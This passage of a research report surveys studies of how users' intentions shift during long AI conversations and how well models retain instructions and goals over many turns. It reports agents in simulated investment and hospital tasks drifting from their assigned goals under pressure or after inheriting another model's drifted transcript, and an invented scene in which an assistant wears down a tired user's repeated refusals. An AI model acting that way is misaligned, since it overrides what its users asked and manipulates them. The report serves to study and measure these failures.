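Some changes of verdict are noise. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, too little to distinguish from chance. Individual ratings varied so much that only a shift of more than about 4.4 points could be confidently read as a real change of view. Despite the paper's title, this is better evidence that people are inconsistent than that their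 standards move in one direction.

The researchers also used the first ratings to tune a system that selected AI-generated ideas. The apparent improvement in the second round disappeared once they corrected for how much each person's rating of the repeated idea had shifted. The correction is noisy and could hide a modest gain. Still, an assistant that closely fits what a user said on one day is partly fitting how the user happened to judge things that day.

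### Targets that form along the way

*The Boundaries of Automation*, a theoretical paper from July 2026, makes a more radical claim. Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026), in *The Boundaries of Automation*, argue that in some tasks there is no complete intention for the assistant to discover at the start. They call this target emergence. A target is whatever determines what counts as success, and $G_0$ is the one the user states first, while $G_t$ is the one she endorses after a long interaction. On the usual view, a good enough assistant could work out most of $G_t$ from $G_0$. On theirs, each new target depends on everything that has happened so far:

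$$G_{t+1} = \Phi_G(\mathcal{H}_t)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_t$ is the history of drafts, replies and judgements up to that point, and $\Phi_G$ is the process that turns this history into the next target.

Their example is a user who asks for a picture of a modern coffee shop. After looking at several, she realises she wants a warm, quiet neighbourhood café. The first pictures may have been exactly what she asked for.

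Fourati and colleagues distinguish three ways a target can emerge. It is revealed if the user had it all along but couldn't put it into words. It is refined if it becomes more specific while keeping its general direction. It is constituted if the standard of success changes, as when a designer who wanted a minimalist look decides that accessibility matters more.

Their "refined" is looser than this report's "refinement". It doesn't rule out reversed cases, so the analyst's switch from 90 days to 30 could qualify because she is still counting recent buyers. It also doesn't require endorsement, which they treat separately. They measure how far the target moves between turns as a distance, $\Delta_t = D(G_t, G_{t+1})$, and note that a small distance doesn't mean the user is content. The analyst may have kept a definition for ten reports because she likes it or because she has never examined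 it.

One objection is that the user always preferred cosy cafés and the pictures only reminded her. Fourati and colleagues accept this for revealed targets but think it fails when the standard itself changes. The theory makes the testable prediction that people who start with similar targets will end with different ones if they see different sequences of proposals. But the paper contains no measurements, and Fourati and colleagues concede that ordinary changes of mind could produce a similar pattern.

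### One question taken to two assistants

*Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (Çögenli, September 2026) comes close to that comparison. Çögenli developed one research question into two complete papers, one with Claude Opus 5 and the other with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models worked from the same 843 turns of conversation, held over five sessions between an AI assistant and a founder who was building a mobile app. The fixed question was how a user keeps such work continuous when the system has limited context and memory. Çögenli gave both models the same opening prompt and the same goal of a publishable article, and barred any deliberate transfer of ideas between the two projects.

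Both projects soon shifted focus from whether the assistant could recall earlier work to whether that work was still usable, and then they diverged. The Claude project first divided the conversations into episodes. The researcher objected that this seemed to cut through the process, and a check found that 68 of 128 moments when someone fixed a decision fell outside the episodes. After more failed attempts to isolate the work of maintaining continuity, the paper took that scattered work as its subject and called it "continuity labour".

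In the ChatGPT project, the researcher worried that increasingly detailed analysis was obscuring the whole. The assistant proposed going through all 843 messages in order. This drew attention to events outside the chat, such as buying web domains and registering a trademark. The founder's assistant couldn't have forgotten these events because it had never had information about them. The second paper became a study of "project state", the changing condition of a project spread across many places.

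So one $G_0$ led to two different versions of $G_t$, and both were defensible. The study can't show that the choice of assistant caused the difference. It had one researcher and one project per assistant, and two projects with the same assistant might have diverged just as much. The researcher also finished the Claude project first and brought that experience to the second. Çögenli was both the participant and the analyst who later reconstructed the turning points, and acknowledges the risk of making the story neater than what happened. A third project, with Google's Gemini, was dropped because the system miscounted the conversations and Çögenli couldn't confirm that it had processed all of them.

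The transcripts bear more directly on endorsement. When ChatGPT proposed testing its current explanation against alternatives, the researcher replied, "I am very curious to see where this will go. Let's continue." This reply allowed more work without accepting any conclusion. ChatGPT then compared five explanations and provisionally kept its own. In 48 of 104 coded replies to ChatGPT, the researcher's position hadn't changed in substance since the previous message, even though the work went on. Çögenli adds that an unchanged position isn't a rejection either.

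This is one person's reading of their own conversations, but a single clear case is enough to show that "let's continue" doesn't have to mean "I agree". Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs had already warned about this in conversations between people. A program that counted every such message as acceptance would have recorded endorsements that the researcher never gave.

### How far the assistant shapes what the user wants

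If users form their intentions by reacting to outputs, whoever produces the outputs has some influence on those intentions. Fourati and colleagues think this is unavoidable, since any suggestion can change what a person notices. They reserve "manipulation" for influence that undermines the user's ability to recognise, inspect, contest or redirect it. They also warn of "target collapse", in which many users settle too early on the few options a system tends to offer.

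Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, propose a way this could happen. People phrase questions according to what they already believe, hand over some of the thinking to the AI, and get replies that suit them. Over many conversations they consider fewer alternatives and become more confident without learning anything new. In this paper "drift" is a change in the user, usually one she doesn't notice. The paper draws the steps from earlier research, but presents the overall account as a set of conjectures and reports no new data.

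Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, traces the drift to how the assistant interprets the user. Yao distinguishes what a message says from what the assistant infers from its context. Each reply relies on such inferences and stays in the conversation, where it influences the next one. Over time, the history can outweigh the user's latest message. In Yao's invented example, an exhausted employee repeatedly tells the assistant that she doesn't want to write a report that night. The assistant keeps offering easier ways to write it, and she gives in after it finally argues that she is still there, talking to it.

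The feedback loop is consistent with how context windows work. Yao also claims that the system selects whichever reply will keep the user talking, but the only support for this is the scene and some reasoning.

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists five controlled studies that looked at outcomes such as loneliness, intimacy and emotional dependence in people who used chatbots for three to twelve weeks. None of the outcomes it describes is a change in what a user meant by a term or wanted from a task. The participants also knew that researchers were recording their conversations, which may have changed how they behaved.

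The closest measurement to the analyst's situation is still that of the dietitians and teachers who borrowed criteria from the answers in front of them. They did so in a single sitting, and nobody checked whether the borrowed criteria lasted. It is reasonable to worry about slow, unnoticed influence on a user's definitions over weeks, but nobody has yet measured such an effect.

### Three standards for what the user wants

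An evaluator could judge the assistant by the user's first statement, her latest one, or what she would accept if she saw the old and new versions side by side.

The first statement is easy to find and hard to tamper with. It fails in the coffee-shop case, where an assistant that kept drawing modern coffee shops would score perfectly and the user would get nothing she wanted. It is still useful for detecting change, as long as the evaluator doesn't assume the change is wrong.

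Using the latest statement fixes this, and it is the right rule for an explicit, informed instruction such as "use 30 days from now on." But the latest statement may rest on a misunderstanding. Suppose that in week six, after logins have crept into the query, the analyst writes, "Same definition as last week, please." Read literally, she has approved the login rule, but she means the 30-day rule still printed at the top of the report. The latest statement misleads in a different way with Yao's tired employee. She knows exactly what she is agreeing to, but her last message records that she stopped resisting, and an evaluator who read only that message would miss her earlier refusals.

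The side-by-side standard handles the week-six case well. The evaluator shows the analyst both rules and the three customers who logged in without buying, then asks which result she wants, so she doesn't have to notice the discrepancy herself. The Chatbot Arena votes suggest that her choice between two versions will be steadier than her opinion of either one alone.

Even a correct prediction can fail if the system acts on it too early. Fourati and colleagues imagine a system that correctly predicts that the user will come to prefer the neighbourhood café and shows it to her at the start. She may turn it down because she hasn't yet made the comparisons that would change her mind. The analyst's manager might likewise reject a sensible definition if he sees only the final wording and not the odd cases that led to it.

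If the evaluator asks late, the user has already seen any slanted parts of the conversation. Suppose every report for two months has described logins as the true sign of a healthy shop, and the analyst has come to believe it. When the evaluator shows her both rules, she picks logins. Her choice is sincere and informed about the cases, so it is a revision by the definitions here. The evaluator should still check where the idea came from and whether the reports left out reasons to doubt it.

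The evaluator can follow the latest explicit instruction by default and use the side-by-side question when a change reverses decided cases and the record doesn't show that the user knew it would. The question should include the reason for the change and the arguments against it, so that a user who has forgotten the discussion can judge the change fairly.

### What counts as evidence of endorsement

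The evidence in a transcript varies greatly in strength. The order below is based on the distinctions above, not on an experiment comparing the types of evidence.

| What the user does | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Asks for the next chart, or says "let's continue" | She is willing for the work to go on |
| Praises the report | She likes the report, but may not know which definition it uses |
| Replies "fine" to a long message that mentions the change | Weak acceptance, since she may have missed that part |
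| Accepts the change after seeing which cases it reverses | Informed acceptance |
| States the new rule in her own words, gives a reason and applies it correctly to a new case | Informed acceptance, and good evidence that she and the evaluator mean the same rule |

The last row matters because the two participants with the hashtag rule would both have said yes to "no hashtags", and only a case like "#Nike" could have revealed that they disagreed.

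The evaluator should also record who first suggested the change. If the analyst raised it before any report used it, it probably didn't come from the assistant's outputs. If the new meaning appeared in a report first and she adopted it two weeks later, her acceptance may still be genuine, but the evaluator should examine her reasons more closely. Notes she made before seeing any output help with this, which is the practical reason for Szymanski and colleagues' advice to experts.

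Çögenli suggests that software let users mark a proposal as provisional, accepted, rejected or still under test, and that a request to keep testing leave the mark unchanged. With such marks, "let's continue" would no longer be ambiguous. But the marks are only reliable if users read what they approve, and a user who has to approve twenty small changes a week will probably stop reading them. It therefore makes sense to ask for explicit approval only for changes that reverse decided cases and for unstated assumptions that affect many people or a lot of money.

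For an important definition, the evaluator can ask the user again some days later, with the two versions in reverse order and no label showing which is newer. If her answer changes, the first answer was weaker evidence than it looked, but this doesn't prove that she has changed her mind, given how much the Duke researchers' ratings of an identical idea moved. The evaluator should then go through the disputed cases with her before calling the assistant's version right or wrong.

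## How well instructions and goals persist over long contexts

Suppose the analyst keeps her 90-day definition unchanged after week one and asks for a new report each week. If the reports stop following it, the assistant is at fault, and an evaluator doesn't have to work out whether she changed her mind.

Tests built on this case give a model an instruction at the start, continue the conversation with requests that leave the instruction in force, and check every reply. Let $c_{i,t}$ be 1 if the reply at turn $t$ of conversation $i$ follows everything still in force, and 0 otherwise. With $N$ conversations, the accuracy at turn $t$ is

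$$A_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_{i,t}$$

If 90 of 100 replies comply on turn 1 and 64 comply on turn 50, accuracy has fallen by 26 percentage points. The first turn provides a necessary baseline because models fail some instructions immediately, and those failures aren't forgetting.

Most of these tests use side constraints, which are standing instructions about how to do the work or what to avoid, such as "reply in Dutch". Others test whether the model keeps pursuing its main goal.

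### From ten turns to fifty

Early tests used short conversations. By January 2025, leading models had near-perfect scores on older tests such as MT-Bench, so *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) introduced 273 harder conversations of at most ten turns. In 69 of them, the user's first message sets a rule for the whole conversation. For example, a user planning a children's film festival rules out films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18, and later asks for historical films.

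The best of six models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 41.4% across this and three other kinds of challenge. Annotators kept a conversation only if at least three of the six models failed it, so this figure doesn't estimate how often models forget instructions in ordinary use.

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) used 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. They took their constraints from a million real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns" and "All responses must be snarky". They used judge models to help remove constraints that rarely applied, that models followed without being told, or that judges couldn't agree on, which left 1,446 constraints. They also took 200 fictional people from Persona Hub, an existing collection of character profiles, and had another model write 50 questions that each person might ask an assistant during a day.

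The researchers then ran the same 200 sets of questions under seven schedules of constraints, grouped into five regimes. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell between turns 1 and 50. Replace and Add also have versions with a change every five turns.

| Regime | What the user does | Average fall, 11 models | Fall, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Gives one constraint on turn 1 | 26 | 10.5 |
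| Tuples | Gives three constraints on turn 1 | 38 | 24 |
| Replace | Swaps the constraint for a new one every ten turns | 23 | 11.5 |
| Add | Adds a constraint every ten turns, up to three | 65 | 40 |
| Everything | Adds or replaces constraints at random intervals | 27 | 9 |

The paper's headline figure for a single constraint is a fall of more than 11%, which is close to the result for Gemini, the strongest model overall. The average fall is more than twice as large, and individual models lost between 4.5 and 54.5 points. A small loss isn't always a good sign, because a model with a low starting score has less room to fall.

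The Add figure overstates forgetting, because the model has one constraint to satisfy on turn 1 and three on turn 50. Tuples is the fairer comparison, because the model has three constraints throughout. Once the third constraint is added, accuracy is lower under Add than under Tuples, so receiving instructions one at a time seems to make them harder to follow. The analyst's project is more like Add, since her decisions about gift cards and refunds come up weeks apart.

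In the Replace regime, average accuracy returns to about its first-turn level whenever the user gives a new constraint, even on turn 41. A long history therefore doesn't stop a model from following an instruction it has just received. The instructions also usually stayed within the context window. Conversations averaged 25,000 to 41,000 tokens depending on the regime, and most of the models could hold at least 128,000, though some conversations did reach the limit.

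An AI judge, GPT-oss-120B, marked the replies. In a check on answers written to obey or break a constraint, it accepted 88.3% of the compliant ones and wrongly accepted 0.7% of the violations. If it errs at the same rates on every turn, and the true share of compliant replies is $p$, the measured accuracy for one constraint is

$$A = 0.883p + 0.007(1-p)$$

A real fall of 10 points then shows up as 8.8, so the average measured fall of 26 points would correspond to a real fall of about 30. The judge is given only the reply and the constraint, so judging doesn't get harder as the conversation grows.

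A more serious limitation for an evaluator of shared definitions is that SEQUOR leaves out constraints on content, partly because Canaverde and colleagues found them harder to extract from the chats. The pool includes "Be snarky" but nothing like "an active customer is anyone who bought something in the last 90 days." The invented users also ask 50 separate questions, whereas the analyst's assistant can reuse last week's query. Her definition might survive much better than a rule about pronouns, or it might fail less visibly, and SEQUOR doesn't test which.

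### Conversations that last until the user gives up

A test with a fixed number of turns gets easier as models improve. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces *EvolIF*, a benchmark in which a conversation continues for as long as the model does well enough. The simulated user starts with three points of patience, loses one after each failed turn and gets all three back after a success. The conversation ends when the points run out. The user also changes topics and constraints, so the scores combine how well a model remembers instructions with how well it updates them.

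GPT-5 did best of the ten models. It lasted 19.3 turns on average and satisfied every constraint on 14.1 of them, with a longest unbroken run of 8.8. Llama 4 Maverick satisfied every constraint on only 3.9 turns. The results depended heavily on the user's patience. With partial credit for the share of constraints satisfied on each turn, GPT-5 scored the equivalent of 17.1 successful turns when the user had three points of patience and 7.0 when the user had one.

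Jia and colleagues also report robustness, the share of turns in a conversation that fully succeed, and recovery, the share of failures followed immediately by a success. GPT-5 scored 66.4% on robustness and 29.1% on recovery. Both figures are lower than they would be in a fixed-length test, because every completed conversation must end with three failures in a row. The highest possible robustness over $n$ turns is therefore $(n-3)/n$, or 84% for a 19-turn conversation, and the final three failures also count as two missed recoveries.

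The same rule helps explain why many conversations end around turn 4, since a user with three points can't leave before the end of turn 3. The researchers also find a steep drop around turns 11 and 12, which they attribute to the growing number of topics and instructions the model has to track.

Some of these failures have causes other than forgetting. Grok-4-Fast obeyed 95% of the instructions to avoid a word but only 9% of those to use a word an exact number of times. It probably couldn't do the counting, even when the user had just asked.

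### Whether an unrelated request pushes out a rule

People who build software with AI report setting a rule, asking for something else, and then finding the rule gone. Sato (2026), in *Repair as Representational Work*, collected public accounts of such projects. One developer had told the tool to store money as a whole number of the currency's smallest unit, so that £4.99 becomes 499 pence. The tool complied at first but dropped the rule when it regenerated the code.

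Sato tested that explanation on Claude Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT 5.5. He asked each model for a small shopping-cart program, then told it to keep all money in whole minor units. He next made an unrelated request for a function that lists the three most expensive items. Finally, he asked for the complete program and checked how it handled money.

He discarded two of the 20 trials because their records were faulty and one because the model hadn't adopted the rule properly. He also rightly excluded two in which the model said it had kept the rule but didn't show the code to confirm it. The model kept the rule in all 15 remaining trials. In a second set of ten trials, the third step was a request to rename and reorganise the program. The model had adopted the rule in eight of these trials and kept it in all eight.

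Finding no losses in $n$ trials doesn't mean the loss rate is zero. The highest rate compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

or 18% for 15 trials and 31% for eight. Suppose the true rate were 5% for each unrelated request. Fifteen trials would still show no losses nearly half the time, yet over 50 such requests the rule would survive in only about 8% of projects.

Sato's trials also made the rule easy to keep. It was the whole subject of a message only two turns earlier, and the program had fewer than about 100 lines. The developers in Sato's collection often worked across many files, with tens or hundreds of turns between setting a rule and the model losing it. The models rewrote the entire program in seven of the 15 trials and kept the rule each time, so rewriting code within a chat probably isn't enough to make a model lose a rule, at least in a small program.

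### Keeping a goal under pressure

An agent is a model that uses tools to work through many steps, often without a person checking each step. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents keep the goal in their system prompt when everything around them favours another. The agent manages investments for a fictional firm, Apex Capital, and its goal is either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in.

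The agent then receives news stories and emails that favor the other goal. A pension trustee might complain about poor returns, for example, but nobody directly orders the agent to switch goals. The user's instruction therefore still applies, just as the 90-day rule would if the analyst's colleagues kept sending her articles about website traffic.

To measure drift, the researchers first run the agent without pressure and record $\phi_b$, the share of its available budget that it puts into stocks suited to its goal. They record the same share under test conditions as $\phi_e$. Drift through actions is

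$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

An agent that invests 80% of its budget in suitable stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. Comparing against the no-pressure baseline avoids attributing the agent's ordinary investment mistakes to pressure.

Some runs add a temporary goal. The system prompt tells the agent to make money first, until the fund reaches a certain size, and then to return to cutting emissions. This change is part of the original instruction, so an agent that misses it has departed from what the user asked. Here the researchers also measure drift through inaction. If $\psi$ is the share of the final portfolio still in stocks that suit the temporary goal, then

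$$GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_e - \psi_b)$$

This detects an agent that buys the right new stocks but never sells the old ones. The four models' results varied with the test and the prompt's wording.

| Model | Drift from a profit goal under pressure, with a plain prompt | After a temporary goal, with a forceful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 0.9 | None through actions in 240 runs, slight through inaction |
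| GPT-4o | Above 0.9 | Substantial |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | Near zero through actions unless pressure was added, growing through inaction |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | Substantial after only 16 steps |

In the paper's most successful case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens. But the same model almost entirely abandoned a profit goal when the prompt simply stated it. A more forceful prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only" and told it to ignore emissions completely, nearly eliminated drift when pressure was the only difficulty.

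Some of the apparent drift under the plain prompt may have come from how the model interpreted its goal. A fund manager told to maximise profit might reasonably think that angry stakeholders and polluted groundwater matter too. The forceful prompt both rules out that reading and adds emphasis, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Either effect would make "only purchases count, and logins never do" safer for the analyst than a bare definition.

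When the goal was to cut emissions, scores under the plain prompt were lower, between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through actions. In the analyst's project, this would look like a new chart that follows her rule while an old query elsewhere in the report doesn't.

### Distance or example

Arike and colleagues tested whether an instruction loses influence because so much text separates it from the reply. They replaced the whole temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower than in the original runs for nearly every score, so length alone explains little of it. However, a repeated token is unusually easy to ignore, and fifty pages of real discussion might not be.

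The researchers think pattern-matching matters more. After an agent has pursued profit for many steps, the transcript is full of examples of it doing so, and the model continues the pattern. The researchers replaced the agent's earlier replies with a meaningless sentence and left the user's messages unchanged. The more of these replies the context contained, the worse the agent performed afterwards, and performance tended to fall most in the models that had drifted most before.

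Most of those correlations weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive. The measure is also flawed, because an agent that copies nonsense can't use its tools and so gets the maximum drift score without adopting a rival goal. The experiment shows that bad examples can derail an agent, but it is weaker evidence that agents pick up goals from them.

Work on steering, which adjusts a model's behaviour while it writes, also provides evidence against the idea that instructions weaken simply because they are further back in the conversation. The method in *DIAL* (2026) pushes a model towards a chosen concept at every token, so the push is always recent. Over turns 2 to 10, the steered model still scored 0.65 lower than it did on the same requests asked alone. Adding earlier conversation to half of the training requests kept the overall score between 1.33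 and 1.49 across ten turns, compared with 0.75 at turn 10 without it. Part of the weakness may therefore come from training on single replies, which developers can change.

Alternatively, the model may be unable to tell which parts of a transcript are meant to last. In an example from *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026), a user asks for every reply to begin with the letter "o", and the model has stopped doing it by turn 2. The paper proposes a separate store for standing instructions. Removing the store cut the instruction-adherence score from 8.18 to 1.95, but the rest of the system omits turns that look irrelevant to the current question, so without the store the model may never see the rule. The result is a good argument for a separate store in such a system, but it is weak evidence about models that read the full transcript.

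### Drift that passes from one model to another

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used an even more explicit prompt and a score that can return to zero if the agent corrects itself:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{\text{suitable investments} - \text{unsuitable investments}}{\text{total budget}}$$

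An agent scores 0 if all its holdings are in suitable stocks, 0.5 if they are split evenly between suitable and unsuitable ones, and 1 if they are all in unsuitable ones. Over 30 steps under pressure, the newer models showed essentially no drift, but the older GPT-4o mini drifted.

The newer models then continued for ten steps from a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further from the goal. Models that reason step by step before acting did better, but in this mode Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often identified the correct goal and still failed to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In the hardest version, which combined an inherited transcript with a long temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did.

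This supports the pattern-matching explanation, since the newer models had the right instruction and had followed it without the bad examples. The evidence is narrow because the pressure test used a single GPT-4o mini transcript. Some models also put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the old ones, which Menon and colleagues count as drift because the prompt tells the agent to use its total budget. The prompt's earlier wording was less clear about this, and making it explicit almost eliminated GPT-5-mini's drift.

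The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the researchers told agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. Most models that inherited GPT-4o mini's transcript returned to the assigned order, and only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift in the pressure test. This may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but the models may also have had their own views about insurance and need. With only five runs per condition, these explanations are hard to separate.

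If the analyst switches assistants halfway through the project, even a better model may inherit the drift by reading five weeks of reports that count logins and continuing to count them. Asking it to state the definition wouldn't be enough to catch this. Arike and colleagues found that agents' stated goals closely tracked their drift, but several of the newer models stated the right goal and then acted on it badly.

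### Whether the decline levels off

*SEQUOR* describes accuracy that keeps falling over 50 turns. *Drift No More?* argues instead that drift settles at a stable level and that reminders lower it. The paper compares a test model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, which receives the original goal and the same conversation. At each point in a reply, both assign probabilities to the possible next tokens. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between these probabilities:

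$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\ln\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

Here $q_t(y)$ is the test model's probability for token $y$, and $p_t(y)$ is the reference model's. Suppose a report can continue with either "90" or "30". If the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the test model gives each 0.5, then $D_t = 0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.1) \approx 0.51$. If both models give the same probabilities, $D_t$ is zero.

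The researchers describe how divergence changes from one turn to the next as

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

where $g_t$ is the model's systematic tendency to move closer to the reference or further away, $\eta_t$ is random variation and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a reminder. The level $D^*$ at which divergence stops changing on average is the equilibrium. To estimate it, they fit the straight line $D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$. A negative $b$ means that high values tend to fall back, and the line crosses zero at $D^* = -a/b$.

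They tested three small or mid-sized open models in an eight-turn rewriting task and in simulated shopping and airline conversations where the models played the customers. Divergence fluctuated but didn't keep growing. When they restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7, the estimated equilibrium for LLaMA-3.1-8B fell from 20.4 to 17.6, and a judge model's ratings improved for all three models.

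The negative slope is weak evidence of an equilibrium. Suppose divergence rises slowly and steadily, with some random noise on each turn. A lower value will usually follow an unusually high one because the noise was high the first time. The fitted slope is then negative even though the underlying level never stops rising. Eight or ten turns are too few to rule out this explanation.

The paper's mathematical bound can also require a negative distance, which is impossible. It limits the distance from equilibrium to a shrinking term plus $(\epsilon - \bar\delta)/(1-\lambda)$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest random disturbance, $\bar\delta$ is the average strength of reminders and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. When $\bar\delta$ is larger than $\epsilon$, the second term is negative, so the bound eventually falls below zero as the first term shrinks. The researchers offer the bound as an aid to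 interpretation, and it should be used only as one.

Even so, a levelling-off is compatible with the fall in *SEQUOR*. Suppose every conversation starts out compliant, 2% of the compliant ones lapse on each turn, and 4% of the lapsed ones return. The share that comply changes according to

$$A_{t+1} = 0.98A_t + 0.04(1 - A_t)$$

and settles at $0.04/(0.02+0.04)$, or 67%. By turn 50 it has fallen from 100% to 68%, a loss much like the ones Canaverde and colleagues measured, and it has almost stopped falling. Both descriptions would be right about the same model, depending on which turns the researcher looked at.

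Compliance and divergence can also change independently, and compliance is the better measure for checking a definition. A 200-word reply that uses one forbidden word fails in *SEQUOR*, but that word may barely affect a divergence computed over the whole reply. If the test model and GPT-4.1 both stop following the analyst's rule in the same way, divergence stays low even though every report is wrong. Divergence can also be high when both models' reports are correct but phrased differently.

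The studies agree more closely on the remedy. *Drift No More?* found that restating the goal helped, and the recoveries in the Replace regime show that fresh instructions still work late in a conversation. Briefly restating the 90-day rule before each report is therefore an easy precaution. The benefit may wear off, since divergence rose again after some of the reminders.

### Persistent or merely stuck

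A program that ran the same 90-day query every week would score 100% on a test where the rule never changes, but it would keep running that query after the analyst switched to 30 days. Of SEQUOR's Single, Tuples and Replace regimes, only Replace would expose this failure.

Menon and colleagues found something like this problem in real models. They ran agents for 15 steps with a profit goal, then changed the system prompt to an emissions goal and ran them for 10 more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, though both had held steady under pressure in the first test. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it reasoned first.

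The change was an unannounced edit at the top of a long transcript, and messages in favor of the old goal kept coming. So the switch is much easier to notice when a user tells the assistant to use 30 days. But an evaluator can't tell from a high persistence score alone whether an assistant is following the user's instruction or just repeating what it did before.

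## Whether models follow a request that unfolds or changes

An assistant can remember every instruction and still use the wrong definition. It may keep one the analyst has replaced, or one it guessed before she had finished explaining. Suppose she first asks "How many active customers do we have?" and adds in later messages that "active" means they bought something, and that she wants the last 90 days. The assistant may already have answered the first message with a count of logins, and that answer stays in the conversation while she supplies the rest.

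### Requests revealed piece by piece

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse models do when a request unfolds over several messages. They split problems with known answers into pieces called shards. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. The first shard gives only the overall goal, and each later message adds at most one fact. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user, choosing the fact that fits best at each point and phrasing it naturally.

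If a model learns about the melting last, it may already have worked out that Jay needs three hours to make 60 snowballs at 20 an hour. But 8 snowballs melt each hour, so he gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours, and the model has to discard its earlier answer rather than add to it.

Laban and colleagues compared three ways of giving the same information: the original problem in one message, the problem split into pieces ("shards") and listed in one message, and the shards spread over several turns. The list and the conversation contain the same facts in much the same words, so any gap in performance between them is mostly due to spreading the information over several turns. They tested 15 models on 600 problems of six kinds, including programming, database queries and summaries, with ten runs for each problem and format.

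On average, models kept 95.1% of their original score with the list but lost 39% of it in conversation. GPT-4.1's accuracy on database queries was 93.0% with the original question, 86.5% with the list and 46.0% in conversation. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores themselves are out of date. The scoring was generous to the conversations, because a run counted as a success if any answer along the way was right.

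Two of the models also got worse when the researchers split a request into just two messages. But scores barely changed in a translation task where each message added two more sentences, since the sentences already translated stayed correct. The loss seems to depend on new facts that change the whole answer, as the melting does. A new rule in the analyst's definition can likewise change every total in the report.

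Models also became much less consistent. For each problem, Laban and colleagues took the scores $S$ from the ten runs and defined aptitude and unreliability as

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Moving from a single message to a conversation lowered models' aptitude by 16% on average and raised their unreliability by 112%. Unreliability is how much a model's results vary between runs. A model that solves the same six problems out of ten on every run has an unreliability of zero, while one that solves each problem on six runs out of ten has an unreliability of 100, though both average 60%. Good and bad runs of the same conversation differed by about 50 points, so an evaluator who replays a conversation once and gets the right answer has learned little about the next run.

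Newer models have the same problem. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on 750 factual questions that take several steps to answer. Without documents to consult, average answer quality fell by 17% in conversation. With a search tool, it fell by 11.7% when the software searched for everything the user had said so far, and by 16.3% when it searched only for the latest message. These losses are smaller than the 39% from 2025, but the questions are different, so the comparison doesn't show that models have improved.

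The finding about search matters for any assistant that looks things up. If the analyst's latest message is "just the UK ones, please", a search for those words probably won't find the document that defines an active customer.

### Answers that come too early

Laban and colleagues blame much of the loss on assumptions that models make in early answers and then fail to drop. In programming and maths, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. Even the correct programs were 27% longer after a conversation than after a single message, possibly because they contained leftovers from earlier attempts.

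The timing figures show only a correlation. A model that waits has more facts when it answers, and the problems that models tend to answer early may be harder in other ways.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the explanation more directly on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They replayed finished conversations with the user's messages unchanged but replaced each of the assistant's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". If the model's own guesses caused most of the loss, this should have improved the final answers a lot. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller sample, padding the replacements to the length of the original replies gave almost the same gain as leaving them short (0.068 against 0.069), so the gain didn't come from a shorter transcript.

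An average like this can hide larger effects in both directions, because deleting every reply removes useful work along with the bad guesses. The researchers therefore took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than it did with the complete request, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements changed nothing.

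That percentage is probably too high. Each conversation had about six replies that could be replaced, which gave it about six chances to improve. In the tasks with right-or-wrong answers, every selected conversation had also failed, so any random change in the outcome could only be an improvement. Still, one bad guess plausibly ruins some conversations, while others recover from theirs. An evaluator who finds a wrong definition in week five should look for the first reply that used it, which may have come long before the first reply that looked wrong.

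### Silence taken for agreement

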